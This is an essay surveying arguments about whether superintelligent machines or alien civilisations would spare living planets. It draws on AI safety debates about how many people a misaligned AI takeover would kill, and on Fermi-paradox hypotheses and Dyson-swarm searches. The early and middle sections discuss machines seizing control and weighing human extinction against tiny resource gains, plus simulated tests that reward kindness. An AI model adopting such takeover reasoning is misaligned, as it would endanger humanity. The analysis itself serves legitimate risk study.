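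In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says indifferent machines would most likely kill people by making the Earth unlivable. He thinks rapid industry is more likely to do this by wrecking the climate than a Dyson swarm is by blocking the light. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the machines by closer to a month than a year, or by hours or days if growth were as sudden as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

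A month matters because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and that distance shrinks by roughly one light year every year. The volume within reach depends on the cube of the distance, so the fraction lost in a year is

3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

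A month's delay therefore loses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total, or about a third of a galaxy if 20 billion galaxies are within reach. This fraction falls within Christiano's estimate that killing people would increase machines' resources by between a billionth and a trillionth.

On the same scale, leaving the Earth its sunlight uses almost nothing. If each of those galaxies has 100 billion stars, the sunlight that falls on the Earth is about 2 × 10⁻³¹ of all the starlight within reach. Delaying expansion by a month loses nearly 10²⁰ times as much.

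Visitors from another star would lose less by sparing a living planet than machines that originated there would. The visitors would already have factories elsewhere and could build their next probes from neighbouring planets. Sparing the living planet would then deprive them of only a little local sunlight and rock, and would barely delay them.

A civilisation might also have to guard itself against the life it spares. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build a second, and that taking those people apart would be easier than watching them all. Christiano answers that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter adds that several superintelligent police officers for every human would not use much more than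 the humans' own bodies do. A planet whose most intelligent animals have no radio would not need guarding for a very long time.

### What the Earth's sunlight could simulate

A civilisation might think of taking the sunlight from a living planet and using it to simulate the life that had depended on it. At 300 K, 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts is enough to erase about 6 × 10³⁷ bits a second. Photosynthesis supplies enough energy for living things to add at most about 10³³ nucleotides to RNA a second, so the computer could afford

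6 × 10³⁷ ÷ 10³³ = 60,000

bit erasures for each of these events. If it erased fewer than that, the sunlight that falls on the Earth would run a real-time simulation of every nucleotide that life adds. At the potential rate of 10³⁹ nucleotides a second that Landenmark and colleagues calculated, which living things lack the energy to reach, the computer could afford only 0.06 erasures per event.

Sixty thousand bit erasures per added nucleotide would be enough to record which nucleotide was added, but far too few to simulate why. The model of the minimal cell syn3A, scaled up to every cell on Earth, performs about 10¹³ operations for each nucleotide added. If each operation erases one bit, the model exceeds the allowance by a factor of more than 100 million. Simulating the atoms around each addition takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations.

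Cells are also energy-efficient, which limits how much energy a simulation could save. In *The thermodynamic efficiency of computations made in cells*, Kempes, Wolpert and colleagues (2017) compared the energy a cell uses to build a protein with the physical minimum, treating the process as writing a string in an alphabet of 20 amino acids. Choosing one letter from 20 takes at least kT ln 20, the energy of erasing about 4.3 bits. The cell uses four molecules of ATP, its main energy carrier, for each amino acid, which is only about ten times the minimum. A computer at the same temperature that irreversibly recorded every amino acid could therefore save at most about nine tenths of that energy. It could save more on small bacteria, which use extra energy to replace proteins. To save much more, a simulation has to skip events or run reversibly.

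A colder computer can perform more erasures with the same power. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) applies the Landauer limit both to life on planetary surfaces and to computers powered by Dyson structures, including nested ones whose outer layers could run on the waste heat of the inner ones. At 30 K, the same power would allow 600,000 erasures per event. But an ideal radiator at that temperature would need about 7,000 times the surface area of the Earth to shed the heat, and simulating whole cells would still take more than ten million times the available power.

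Reversible computing could help much more, because in principle the machine only needs energy to correct its errors. A machine running on the Earth's sunlight at 300 K could follow the atoms around every nucleotide event only if it erased less than one bit in every 5 × 10¹⁶ operations. Nobody knows whether engineers could build such a machine.

A coarser model would need very little of the Earth's sunlight. Simulating all the insects as networks of neurons takes one part in 300 million of the power the Earth receives from the Sun. Simulating every cell would need a Dyson swarm even if the civilisation took all the Earth's sunlight, which would speed up the work by less than one part in a billion. Wanting to simulate life is therefore a poor reason to take the sunlight that keeps it alive, except for the few models that need about as much power as the planet receives.

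### Whether a small price is small enough

Yudkowsky argues that a rich civilisation would not necessarily spare the Earth just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. His example is Bernard Arnault, a French businessman whose wealth he puts at $170 billion. The Earth's share of the Sun's output is equivalent to $77.18 of that wealth, and Arnault does not give $77.18 to everyone who would like it. He could easily spend that much on an expensive cookie if he wanted one. But if he gave $77 to random purposes until his money ran out, he would fund fewer than three billion of them, and any particular purpose would probably get nothing.

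Some people hope that living things could buy their sunlight instead. They sometimes appeal to comparative advantage, the economist David Ricardo's finding that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one imaginary country makes both hot dogs and buns faster than another, yet each gets the food it wants with less work if the faster country makes extra buns and trades them for hot dogs. The result assumes that both countries go on existing. It does not show that the weaker country's labour is worth more to the stronger one than the land it occupies. Trade did not save horses when their work became worth less than their hay, and a shrimp has even less to sell than a horse.

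Christiano accepts that a machine with no preference either way would kill people. But he argues that if killing them gained it only a billionth to a trillionth of the available resources, even an extremely weak preference for sparing them would be enough to stop it. The question is then whether machines would have that preference. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend much more than that on preserving the environment, and even on respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks preferences form in messy ways, and that few minds would care only about a simple goal.

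He still puts the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover at roughly 50%, mainly because machines might fight one another. Machine society as a whole would gain almost nothing by growing a few days faster, but one faction might gain a large share of everything by getting ahead of its rivals. A race that nobody could stop could therefore destroy a planet that a united civilisation would spare for even a slight reason.

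Soares replied to Christiano that he also thinks a machine might care slightly about something rather like humans. But he expects such a machine to build its own improved version of them, which he does not count as survival.

Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the machines' eventual resources. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth, and keeping them physically alive would fall somewhere between. If misaligned machines take over, he gives an 85% chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care about people or because they trade with someone who does. He then gives about a 20% chance that a small motive is not enough, because the machines are too impatient, are racing one another, or never get round to it. That leaves about a 70% chance that the machines spare people for this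 reason.

After allowing for stronger motives, he puts the chance that industrial growth causes extinction at 15%. He adds 4% for machines that actively want people dead or altered and 5% for the takeover itself, for a total of about 25%. In a later comment he kept the total but became less confident about industrial growth, raising the chance that it kills more than half of humanity to around 35%.

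These are guesses, and Greenblatt describes the post as low-effort notes. They are also about people on Earth, who would have written most of what the machines learned from. Machines that arrive at a planet of shrimp have no such history with the shrimp, so they are less likely to be slightly fond of them. But shrimp do not resist a takeover, so the machines have no strategic reason to kill them.

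### A slight preference and a slight share

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objects that caring slightly about something does not mean giving it a small share of your resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. If saving the Earth requires giving up one galaxy out of a billion, the machine's slight preference for the Earth still has to outweigh everything it could have done with that galaxy's hundred billion suns.

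The disagreement is about what kind of preference the machine has. Suppose it can eventually control G galaxies, and sparing the Earth costs a fraction f of them. One kind of machine adds up the value of everything that exists in the end. If the Earth is worth b galaxies to it, it spares the planet only if

b > fG

With 20 billion galaxies and a month's delay, b has to be about a third of a galaxy, which is hardly a slight preference. Another kind of machine sets aside a share s of its resources for things it cares about a little, and spares the Earth if

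s > f

For this machine, a share of one part in fifty billion is enough, however many galaxies it has.

Greenblatt replies that he always meant the second kind of caring. He agrees that a machine that judges only the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the creatures already using it. But he doubts that advanced minds have to be like that, because people aren't. He suggests that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy. They treat the inhabitants' wishes as a reason to leave them alone, whatever else the matter could become.

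This answers the charge of bad arithmetic, but it doesn't show how likely a machine is to care in this way. The evidence comes from one species, which evolved in small groups whose members depended on one another. Several commenters find it implausible that a superintelligence would share the human habit of ignoring absolute size when the numbers get large. One of them calculates that a human with a hundred times their own weight in supplies ties up matter that could perform some 10³⁹ operations a second. Someone who judges matter by its best possible use would see every living body as an enormous waste. Another commenter replied that, if this reasoning were right, they themselves ought to prefer a universe without biological humans. They called this conclusion somewhat heretical but were not sure it was wrong.

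The second part of the objection is that if very weak motives can decide what happens to a planet, weak motives to improve it count too. A machine might have a slight wish to make the Earth more beautiful, or to fill it with as much intelligent life as possible, and either project could destroy what lives there now. Greenblatt thinks the machines could satisfy such wishes and still keep people alive elsewhere using few extra resources. But this would not protect ecosystems such as coral reefs unless someone moved them too.

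A civilisation with many members may behave like Greenblatt's second kind of machine even if no single member does. If its members own their resources separately and respect one another's property, those who strongly want the Earth left alone can buy it with as little as a billionth of the total wealth, because the others will sell it for anything they value more than a little rock and sunlight. The same wishes would have no effect under a single ruler who values galaxies more.

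### Selling the planet, or a record of it

A machine that does not care about living things might still spare them in trade with someone who does. Greenblatt relies heavily on this possibility. In his later comment, he gives only a 35% chance that the machines would care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping people alive. He gives a 75% chance that trade would make doing so worthwhile for them, provided that they take such trade seriously and nobody offers more for something else.

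In the simplest case, the machines meet another civilisation in space that would give them something in return for sparing living things. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which two parties never communicate but each does what the other would want because it has predicted that the other will do the same. A distant civilisation might do something useful for machines like these if it could work out that they would spare living things in return. Christiano considers arguments of this sort quite strong when so little is at stake. Soares says that whenever he has tried to examine the version Christiano favours, it has looked like mumbo-jumbo.

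Machines may do better to sell stored copies of people than a living planet. Soares concedes that they might plausibly store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. One of Greenblatt's commenters argues that a stored copy would appeal to the widest range of buyers, including some who see people only as a curiosity, and that the machines could rebuild the original surroundings for any buyer who wanted them. They would lose only the buyers who insist on life that was never interrupted. Some collectors might prefer an unaltered copy to a population that had spent millions of years developing in a reserve.

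Greenblatt replies that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something people regard as nearly as bad as death. He has a point about buyers who want to help, because they care what happens to the people in the record. But a buyer who wants to help wild animals might not want them returned to a life of hunger and parasites, and might prefer a scan that allows changes.

A record of a living planet would tend to fall in price, because each buyer can copy it for the next. The planet's continued existence is harder to copy, and buyers who want that have to keep paying for it. They also have to check that they are getting it, because machines that dismantled an ocean and later rebuilt it from a scan might fool a customer who arrived a million years afterwards.

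### Being watched, and being wrong

Christiano suggests another way for people to bargain for their survival. A civilisation that survived the arrival of superintelligence could simulate machines that believe they have just defeated their creators, and offer real resources to those that behave kindly. A machine that had really won could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these tests, so it would have a reason to be kind.

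If the machine thinks there is a probability p that it is being tested, and the reward is worth a fraction r of the resources it would otherwise control, sparing the planet pays when

p × r > f

With f at 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and a reward of one thousandth, a probability of one in 60 million is enough. The weakness of this argument is that other testers might reward something else, such as turning the planet into computers or making a perfect museum copy of it. The machine has to add up all these possible rewards with very little evidence about them. People have an obvious reason to run tests that reward machines for sparing people, but tests that reward sparing other animals, such as shrimp, depend on someone rich caring about those animals.

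Scanning the planet and then dismantling it would be a risky way to pass the test. Greenblatt counts uploading as survival if the people consent or would accept it on reflection, and otherwise as death. A tester with similar views would fail a machine that uploaded everyone by force. Whales can't consent, so the outcome would depend on what the tester thought was good for them, and a machine that only aimed to pass would leave them in the sea.

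The last reason for sparing life does not depend on any other party. Dismantling a planet may be irreversible, and the civilisation might later discover that it had misunderstood its own goals, or that living things were useful in a way it had not imagined. If it waits, the rock and metal stay where they are, and only the sunlight that its machines fail to collect is lost for good. While other matter is available nearby, the civilisation loses almost nothing by waiting.

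This caution is weakest at the start. Machines that have just taken control of the planet they were built on have the most use for its ores and fuel, and may not yet be able to scan much of its life. A few years later they would need the planet less and could record its life better. Because the decision matters most at first, when they are least prepared for it, a cautious civilisation would give up some early growth to protect the planet until it knew more.

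A stored scan satisfies this caution only if the machines can restore the planet's life from it. They could test that before destroying anything by rebuilding a pond from its scan and leaving the copy beside the real pond for a century. If the frogs in the copy stopped breeding, the machines could search the original for what the scan had missed.

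## Checking the answer against the sky

If older civilisations exist, some of them have probably found living planets already. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, calculate that even a single civilisation travelling steadily at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the Galaxy 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Several of the policies open to older civilisations would leave marks that astronomers can look for.

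The planetary scientist Ian Crawford points out that the Galaxy's rocky planets are on average about seven billion years old. If technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did here, a typical civilisation would be 2.5 billion years ahead of ours. But Crawford also notes, in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026), that life on Earth has an unbroken evolutionary history, so nobody has ever taken over the planet for their own purposes.

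The main explanations for this silence assume different policies towards living planets, and they predict different skies.

| Hypothesis | What happens to a living planet | What we should see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zoo | Others watch it and avoid contact | Nothing artificial |
| Transcension | Others mostly ignore it | Brief signals from young civilisations, then silence |
| Planetarium | Others keep it, or a simulation of it, under a false sky | Whatever the builders choose to show |
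| Aestivation | Others leave it alone for now and limit what its inhabitants can do | Normal stars, but fewer events that waste matter |
| Quiet expansion | Small probes observe and record it | Perhaps a few small artefacts |
| Open expansion | Others use it as raw material, with or without a scan | Stars that are dim in visible light and bright in infrared |

(Calculations in this section without a named source are this reference's own.)

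### The zoo hypothesis

The astronomer John Ball proposed in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973) that intelligent life may be nearly everywhere and has set our region aside as a zoo or wilderness. Nielsen's *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (2015) quotes Ball's prediction that we will never find the keepers, because they don't want to be found and have the technology to stay hidden.

Ball gave his reasons more fully in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1985). He thought other civilisations must know we are here, because the Earth is conspicuous and people will certainly start cataloguing living worlds as soon as they can. They might keep their distance because contact would end our independent development. A much older civilisation would already know nearly everything we could discover, so we would become permanent pupils, and Ball said he would rather do research. That explains why people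 might prefer to be left alone, but the watchers would need their own reason to stay away, such as not wanting to lose an independent source of ideas by teaching us theirs.

Watching for so long need not take unusual patience. Nielsen points out that ten thousand years of human civilisation would be 1% of the history of a million-year-old civilisation. A century-long study would be the same share of our history, and scientists already run a few of those.

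The usual objection is that every group able to reach the Earth has to obey the rule. If each of n groups obeys it independently with probability q, the chance that they all do is qⁿ. For a thousand groups that are each 99% reliable, that chance is about one in 23,000. Agreement would be difficult to maintain across the Galaxy, since a message takes 100,000 years to cross it. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) cites calculations indicating that no single authority could stay unified on that scale.

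The rule is also awkward to enforce. A critic quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) points out that the keepers would have to tell other civilisations where the preserve is. If they did so by firing on approaching starships, the starships' owners might retaliate.

A single civilisation that controlled our whole region would avoid most of these problems. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) makes this reply. Sandberg and colleagues add that if the region were large enough, one civilisation's rule would look to us like universal agreement. That civilisation would still have to control its own factions for a very long time. Self-replicating probes could help if their makers fixed the rule before launching them.

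*Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) objects that the hypothesis puts humans at the centre. Long before people appeared, telescopes on other worlds could have shown that the Earth was remarkable, so by now the visitors' machines would be all around us in plain sight. This is a good objection to the idea of a zoo set up for humans. But an observer that wanted to see how life develops undisturbed might have hidden from the start, since it could expect some of that life to build telescopes eventually.

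Sparing one planet means giving up little light, but keepers who want to remain secret have to hide their work at other stars as well as at ours. The Galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and leaving them all shining normally would give up about 2 × 10²⁰ times as much light as letting the Sun shine on the Earth. Curiosity about one biosphere hardly justifies that. The keepers would need another reason to leave the stars alone, or some way of faking our view of them.

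Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024), in *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations*, defend the zoo hypothesis by elimination. They conclude that technological civilisations are either extremely rare in the Galaxy or hiding from us. In a later paper, Crawford explains why he thinks other explanations, such as short-lived civilisations, fail. If one new civilisation arose each year and lasted a thousand years, only about a thousand would exist now. The nearest would probably be several thousand light years away, so our radio telescopes could easily have missed them all. But ten billion would have arisen over the Galaxy's history, at roughly a tenth of its stars, and it would still be odd if none had ever interfered with the Earth.

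Crawford then concedes much of the critics' case. He sees no reason why many civilisations would all follow the same rules, so the zoo hypothesis fits badly with a crowded Galaxy. He concludes that civilisations are probably rare because some step in biological evolution is very unlikely. This leaves a version of the zoo hypothesis with only one old civilisation, or very few.

### Turning inward

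The futurist John Smart published the transcension hypothesis in 2012. He argues that intelligence develops in a predictable direction, as an embryo does, towards ever smaller, denser, faster and more efficient computers. In his account, each gain in density makes further miniaturisation more attractive than expansion into space, until the civilisation lives in something close to a black hole. Smart suggests that black holes would be ideal for computing, gathering energy and meeting other civilisations.

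The idea about meetings depends on the way gravity slows time. A clock held at distance r from the centre of a black hole, whose edge is at distance rₛ, runs slower than a distant clock by the factor

√(1 − rₛ/r)

At a height above the edge of one millionth of the black hole's radius, time passes about a thousand times more slowly, so a century outside would last about five weeks. Civilisations waiting that close to black holes could therefore experience only a small fraction of the time until their black holes merged. Nobody knows whether anything could compute there, or whether information from two civilisations would survive the merger.

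Smart expects outward exploration to teach such a civilisation very little. Space is sparse and much of it is alike, so fast computers at home would produce new knowledge more quickly than distant probes. Conversation would also be slow, because a machine that thinks a million times faster than people would experience the wait for a reply from the nearest star as 8.5 million years. It could send one-way messages, but Smart argues that these would make the civilisations that received them more alike, leaving them with less to eventually contribute to one another. He therefore expects advanced civilisations to adopt a moral rule against sending messages or probes, which amounts to a version of the zoo hypothesis without visits.

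A civilisation that followed this path would leave other biospheres alone, though perhaps not its own. Smart predicts that planets with signs of life will be scarcer in an inner ring of the Galaxy, where older civilisations have turned inward. He also predicts that radio leakage from young civilisations will always stop soon after it starts. Astronomers have found neither radio leakage nor enough living planets to map, so they can't yet test either prediction.

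His argument about knowledge works for general laws but not for accidents of history, such as which genomes a planet holds. To learn those, a civilisation has to send something to look.

Sending something would also cost very little. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a ten-kilogram probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is

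½mv² = 4.5 × 10¹³ joules

which is about as much as the sunlight that falls on one square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. A working launcher would waste some energy, and the probe has to slow down when it arrives. Even so, a civilisation with a Dyson swarm would hardly notice the expense.

Dense computing does not remove the reasons for expansion either. If it makes each star system a thousand times more useful, it makes a second system a thousand times more useful too. Smart's civilisations therefore need some other reason to stay at home. They might fear that a distant colony would become a rival, or they might follow the moral rule he describes. But this explanation works only if every civilisation chooses to stay, and the zoo hypothesis has the same weakness when there are many civilisations.

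### A false sky

The science fiction writer Stephen Baxter proposed the planetarium hypothesis in 2001. It holds that the universe looks empty to us because somebody has built an artificial one around us. The builders might surround real people with false starlight, or generate the whole environment as a virtual reality.

Baxter estimated how much energy a perfect illusion would take. He concluded that a civilisation using the power of an entire galaxy could contain humanity as it is now, but that no conceivable machine could keep up the illusion for a human culture spread over about 100 light years. If he is right, we could test the hypothesis by expanding, because the builders would eventually have to stop us or let the illusion fail.

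Faking only the starlight takes much less power than faking every particle. All the stars together deliver a few millionths of a watt to each square metre, or about three gigawatts to the whole Earth. The projectors would have to be beyond Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, which is about 170 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. A shell at 200 times the Earth's distance from the Sun could supply the right amount of starlight everywhere inside it using less than a thousandth of the Sun's output. If it were a thousandth of a millimetre thick and as dense as water, it would weigh about twice as much as the Earth. It would also have to send the Sun's heat outwards while keeping its inner face as cold as the background radiation of space, and fake comets, cosmic rays and the details of every star's spectrum.

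A false sky would solve the honest zoo's problem with starlight, because the keepers could use the real stars outside, but it is much harder to test. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) notes that critics including the astronomer Carl Sagan have objected to the zoo hypothesis because powerful enough keepers could defeat any test. Such keepers could also make a planetarium show us anything, and no observation can support a hypothesis that fits every possible observation. The same is true if we are simulated. A simulator has a reason to leave out alien neighbours, since Bostrom's estimate of the computing needed is so low only because the simulation leaves things out.

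### Waiting for a colder universe

In the aestivation hypothesis, old civilisations have settled our part of the universe and gone dormant until computing takes less energy. The name comes from animals that aestivate, or sleep through a hot summer. Sandberg and colleagues have to assume that such civilisations arose early, can expand, can coordinate, can defend their territory, at least sometimes choose to wait, and are nearly invisible while they wait.

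The stars could keep shining under this plan. Over its lifetime, a star turns less than 0.1% of its mass into light, so a sleeper that can later convert matter into energy loses little by letting it burn. It loses more when very massive stars collapse into black holes, which lock matter away from some uses, and when colliding galaxies throw gas and stars into intergalactic space. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest looking for places where something suppresses such losses. They also note that steering galaxies would be very visible, and nobody has seen it happen. Any sleepers nearby must either care little about matter beyond their own cluster or not mind losing contact with it.

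The sleepers would leave guards to prevent others from using up their resources. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a ban on launching self-replicating probes. A planet like ours would then be safe for now, as long as its inhabitants did not expand too far. According to the paper, the sleepers might wake in about 270 billion years, or in about 1.4 trillion. The Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable within a billion or two years, so the native life would die out naturally long before anyone wanted its matter.

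Bennett and colleagues dispute the thermodynamics, as described earlier, and they work out exactly when waiting would help. Suppose a civilisation has only one store of heat left, at temperature Tᵣ, and a colder universe at temperature T. If the store holds C joules for each degree, an ideal engine can use it to erase

N = (C / k ln 2) × (Tᵣ/T − 1 − ln(Tᵣ/T))

bits. Waiting for T to fall from 3 K to 0.003 K, with the store at 300 K, allows about a thousand times more erasures. Spending the heat a little at a time as the universe cools would waste nearly all of that gain.

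But this describes a civilisation that has used up every other difference in temperature. Even then, according to Bennett and colleagues, it would not have to wait. It could build a large box, trap some of the cold background radiation inside, and run its engine between the box and the warmer store. The entropy would stay under its control, so it would lose no later opportunity. It could keep building boxes until it ran out of matter, so it has a reason to seize even cold and inert matter now.

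An old civilisation that understood this would be at work now. It would also want to stop starlight from escaping unused into space, but the light of most stars plainly does escape. Bennett and colleagues remark, without offering evidence, that dark matter might be matter that somebody has stored, with a few stars left shining as public art. Without the reward for waiting, aestivation is no longer a good explanation for why such a powerful civilisation would be quiet.

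### Probes that do not take over

The remaining way to reconcile expansion with a quiet sky is to suppose that the expansion is small. In Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum's sustainability solution, civilisations that grow too fast collapse, and the survivors spread slowly or not at all. Geoffrey Landis compared settlement to water seeping through porous rock. If many colonies send out no further colonies, large regions of the Galaxy stay empty even though it has many inhabitants.

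Ivliev, an independent researcher, applies a similar idea to machines. His threshold is "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", meaning machines that can maintain and extend a civilisation's industry and computing beyond its home planet with little help from living beings. After that, he argues, at least some civilisations would send probes for safety as well as knowledge. If p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys everything in one place, V the value of what would be lost, and c the cost of a backup programme, the programme is worthwhile when

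pV > c

V and c have to be in the same units, and the formula assumes that the backup works. Since c is tiny, the condition is easy to meet. A civilisation could send one probe to each of about 10,000 star systems within 100 light years by launching one a year for 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three others, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

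In this account, a civilisation would do most of its computing at home and keep observatories and archives elsewhere. Its probes could study a living planet from orbit or from an airless moon, and they might carry genomes and instructions for restoring ecosystems. This hypothesis fits the earlier estimates best because the civilisation could simulate life with few resources without giving up natural life.

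Ivliev does not think such probes are here. He says the cleanest explanation for finding none is that no civilisation close enough to reach us ever crossed the threshold. That conclusion is premature, because he describes probes of about ten kilograms that hibernate for long periods and rarely communicate, and nobody has searched the asteroids or the outer Solar System for anything so small. Vidal and colleagues make the same objection to earlier writers who concluded from the lack of probes that we are alone.

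Ivliev argues that advanced civilisations would not all stay at home, because their values differ and a few would expand even if most refused. By the same reasoning, a few would expand noisily and take stars apart, which counts against his own proposal that they expand quietly. Quiet expansion can explain an undisturbed sky only if civilisations are few, or if the quiet ones restrain the others.

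### The argument from our survival

Another argument, found in online discussions of AI and UFOs, is based on our survival. Spacefaring aliens would be post-AGI, or at least have equally good technology, so they could use the Earth for something else. If they have reached us and we still exist, they must have either spared us on moral grounds or put us in a simulation. Visible UFOs make little sense in either case, because visitors that capable would not let us notice them by accident.

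Ball made a weaker version of this argument in 1985. If somebody out there could squash us like a bug and has not done so, he wrote, either we are worth more to them alive or we are not much of a nuisance. In the newer argument, post-AGI visitors would want our matter even if we were no nuisance, so the second possibility no longer explains why we are still alive.

The premise about technology is the strongest. A civilisation that can cross interstellar space has probably had computers for a long time, and with an average lead of billions of years, it is very unlikely to arrive just before it learns to build AGI. Some civilisation might have banned AGI and stayed backward in other ways too, but it would have to enforce the ban for as long as it kept travelling.

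There is no direct evidence that anyone has reached us. Crawford replies to people who cite UFOs that they are only assuming a connection between unexplained sightings and alien technology. The argument that begins "if they have reached us" is conditional, so it can be valid even if nobody has come, but in that case we can't use it to learn whether we have kind neighbours.

Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose that before considering our survival we give a 50% chance that nobody has reached us, a 40% chance that visitors who consume everything have, and a 10% chance that visitors who spare life have. Our survival rules out the 40%, so the chance that nobody has come rises to 83% and the chance of visitors who spare life rises to 17%. The first is still five times as likely as the second, because our survival is equally likely under both. There is also a selection effect, since consumed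 planets have no inhabitants left to consider the question.

The premise that indifferent visitors would have consumed us is reasonable if the visitors were machines that build large industries wherever they go. Such machines might have arrived recently and not yet started building, but that is unlikely. If they needed a thousand years to begin and could have come at any time since the Earth formed, the chance that we are living in those thousand years is about one in 4.5 million. A few small probes, however, may lack any instructions to build, so they could leave us alone indefinitely. Some people also argue that the best computers would be nearly reversible and would need matter more than energy. Such machines might leave stars alone, at least while the stars were turning hydrogen into more useful elements, but they would still have a use for planets.

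Even if all these premises hold, morality and a simulation are not the only possible explanations for our being left alone. The visitors might want uncontaminated observations, or have promised another civilisation to leave living planets alone. They might be keeping their options open, or suspect that somebody is testing them. None of these motives requires concern for us. If someone has reached us and left us alone, we can infer only that they had some reason to do so, or no use for the Earth.

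### Searches for Dyson swarms

Open expansion is the easiest policy to look for. The waste heat of a Dyson swarm at 300 K is strongest at an infrared wavelength of about ten micrometres, which NASA's WISE space telescope could detect. Astronomers look for stars that are too faint in visible light and too bright in infrared, then try to rule out dust, which has the same effect.

Matías Suazo and colleagues did a large search of this kind in *Project Hephaistos – I* (2022), using WISE and the European star-mapping telescope Gaia. Among about 270,000 stars within roughly 330 light years, they found that fewer than one in 50,000, or about five in the sample, could have a swarm at about 300 K that captures 90% of the star's light. The limit is much weaker further away. For the 290 million stars in their sample out to about 16,000 light years, it was eight in 10,000, so the search could not rule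 out such swarms around more than 200,000 of them.

In a second paper in 2024, the project examined about five million stars and picked out seven candidates, all small red dwarfs, but none has been confirmed as a swarm. Other astronomers soon found radio sources near three of the candidates. They suggested that dusty galaxies far behind the stars, which would explain both the radio waves and the extra infrared, could probably account for all seven. Sharper radio images published in 2025 showed that the source near one candidate has the properties of a distant galaxy with an active black hole at its centre.

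Searches of other galaxies cover far more stars but can detect only enormous projects. The G-HAT survey used data from the WISE infrared telescope to examine about 100,000 galaxies, and reported in 2015 that none showed signs of a civilisation turning more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight into waste heat. About 50 gave off enough infrared to be consistent with a civilisation converting more than half of the starlight, though dust heated by young stars can produce the same infrared.

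Several kinds of swarm would escape these searches. One that captured 1% of a star's light would be hard to tell from ordinary dust. A swarm at 30 K would glow mainly at about 100 micrometres, well beyond the longest wavelength that WISE measured, although it would have to be far larger than a warmer swarm to shed the same heat. If a swarm hid its star completely, Gaia would not have listed the star. Crawford also mentions work by Brian Lacki indicating that abandoned swarms may soon grind themselves to dust, so even a thorough search today would reveal little about builders who died out a billion years ago.

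The results are still evidence against a civilisation that has been expanding through our part of the Galaxy for millions of years and puts a warm, nearly complete swarm around every star it reaches. If one existed, we should see hundreds of thousands of swarms within 330 light years, but at most about five stars in that range could have one. Civilisations that visibly consume stars are therefore absent from our neighbourhood or extremely rare there. The searches are not evidence for or against quiet observers nearby, because a star with a ten-kilogram probe in orbit looks exactly like a star without one.

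### Evidence that watchers could not easily hide

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch think that people may be able to tell a zoo from an empty Galaxy within about fifty years, if they keep exploring space. The most obvious step is to search the Solar System for artefacts. Erosion and the movement of the crust destroy old evidence on Earth, and Vidal and colleagues cite an estimate that artefacts more than about four million years old are unlikely to be found here. The Moon and asteroids preserve things much longer. Finding a probe would settle the matter, but failing to find one would be little evidence against keepers who remove their traces.

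Crawford has a better test for that case, based on an idea of the astronomer Alexey Arkhipov. A civilisation that mines asteroids produces a lot of debris, and its star's light pushes the smallest specks into interstellar space. Some would eventually drift into the Solar System. Even if keepers could stop every starship that approached the Earth, they might not be able to stop specks of unusual alloy a thousandth of a millimetre across. Scientists could look for these specks in lunar soil.

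Finding specks of alien debris would show that spacefaring civilisations had existed somewhere in the Galaxy, but not that anyone was watching us. If a careful search found none, that would be evidence against there having been many such civilisations, and so against the version of the zoo hypothesis in which many of them are watching us. A single civilisation that cleaned up after itself might still have left too little debris to find.

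Living planets would also be hard to hide. Crawford suggests that if telescopes found many rich biospheres but no technology, we might suspect that other civilisations were concealing themselves. But we would see the same thing if intelligence rarely evolved. He thinks we may eventually need interstellar probes to find out which explanation is right, and whoever sent them would have to decide how closely they should approach any life they found.

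## Deciding what follows for living things nearby

What happens to a living planet depends mainly on what the civilisation that reaches it wants. It may want only general knowledge about life, or it may want to know what will happen on this particular planet. It may care slightly about living things, enough to give up a small share of its resources for them. Or it may want none of these, and see the planet as rock with some water on it. (Calculations in this section without a named source are this reference's own.)

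| Policy | Wants general knowledge | Wants this planet's future | Cares slightly about living things | Wants none of these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watch it in place | Until its models work | Yes, indefinitely | Yes, if it values the animals where they live | Only if it fears them |
| Scan it and leave it | Yes, while it has no other use for the matter | Only alongside watching | Yes, as a backup | Only if a buyer pays for both |
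| Scan it and then use its matter | Yes, once the matter has a better use | Only if it fears the inhabitants | Only if it thinks a copy is good enough | Yes, if it might sell the record |
| Use its matter without a record | Only if it already knows this kind of life | Only if it fears the inhabitants | Only in a race with rivals | Yes, if it is expanding nearby |
| Ignore it | If it can study life closer to home | No | If it expects its help to do harm | Only if it has no business nearby |

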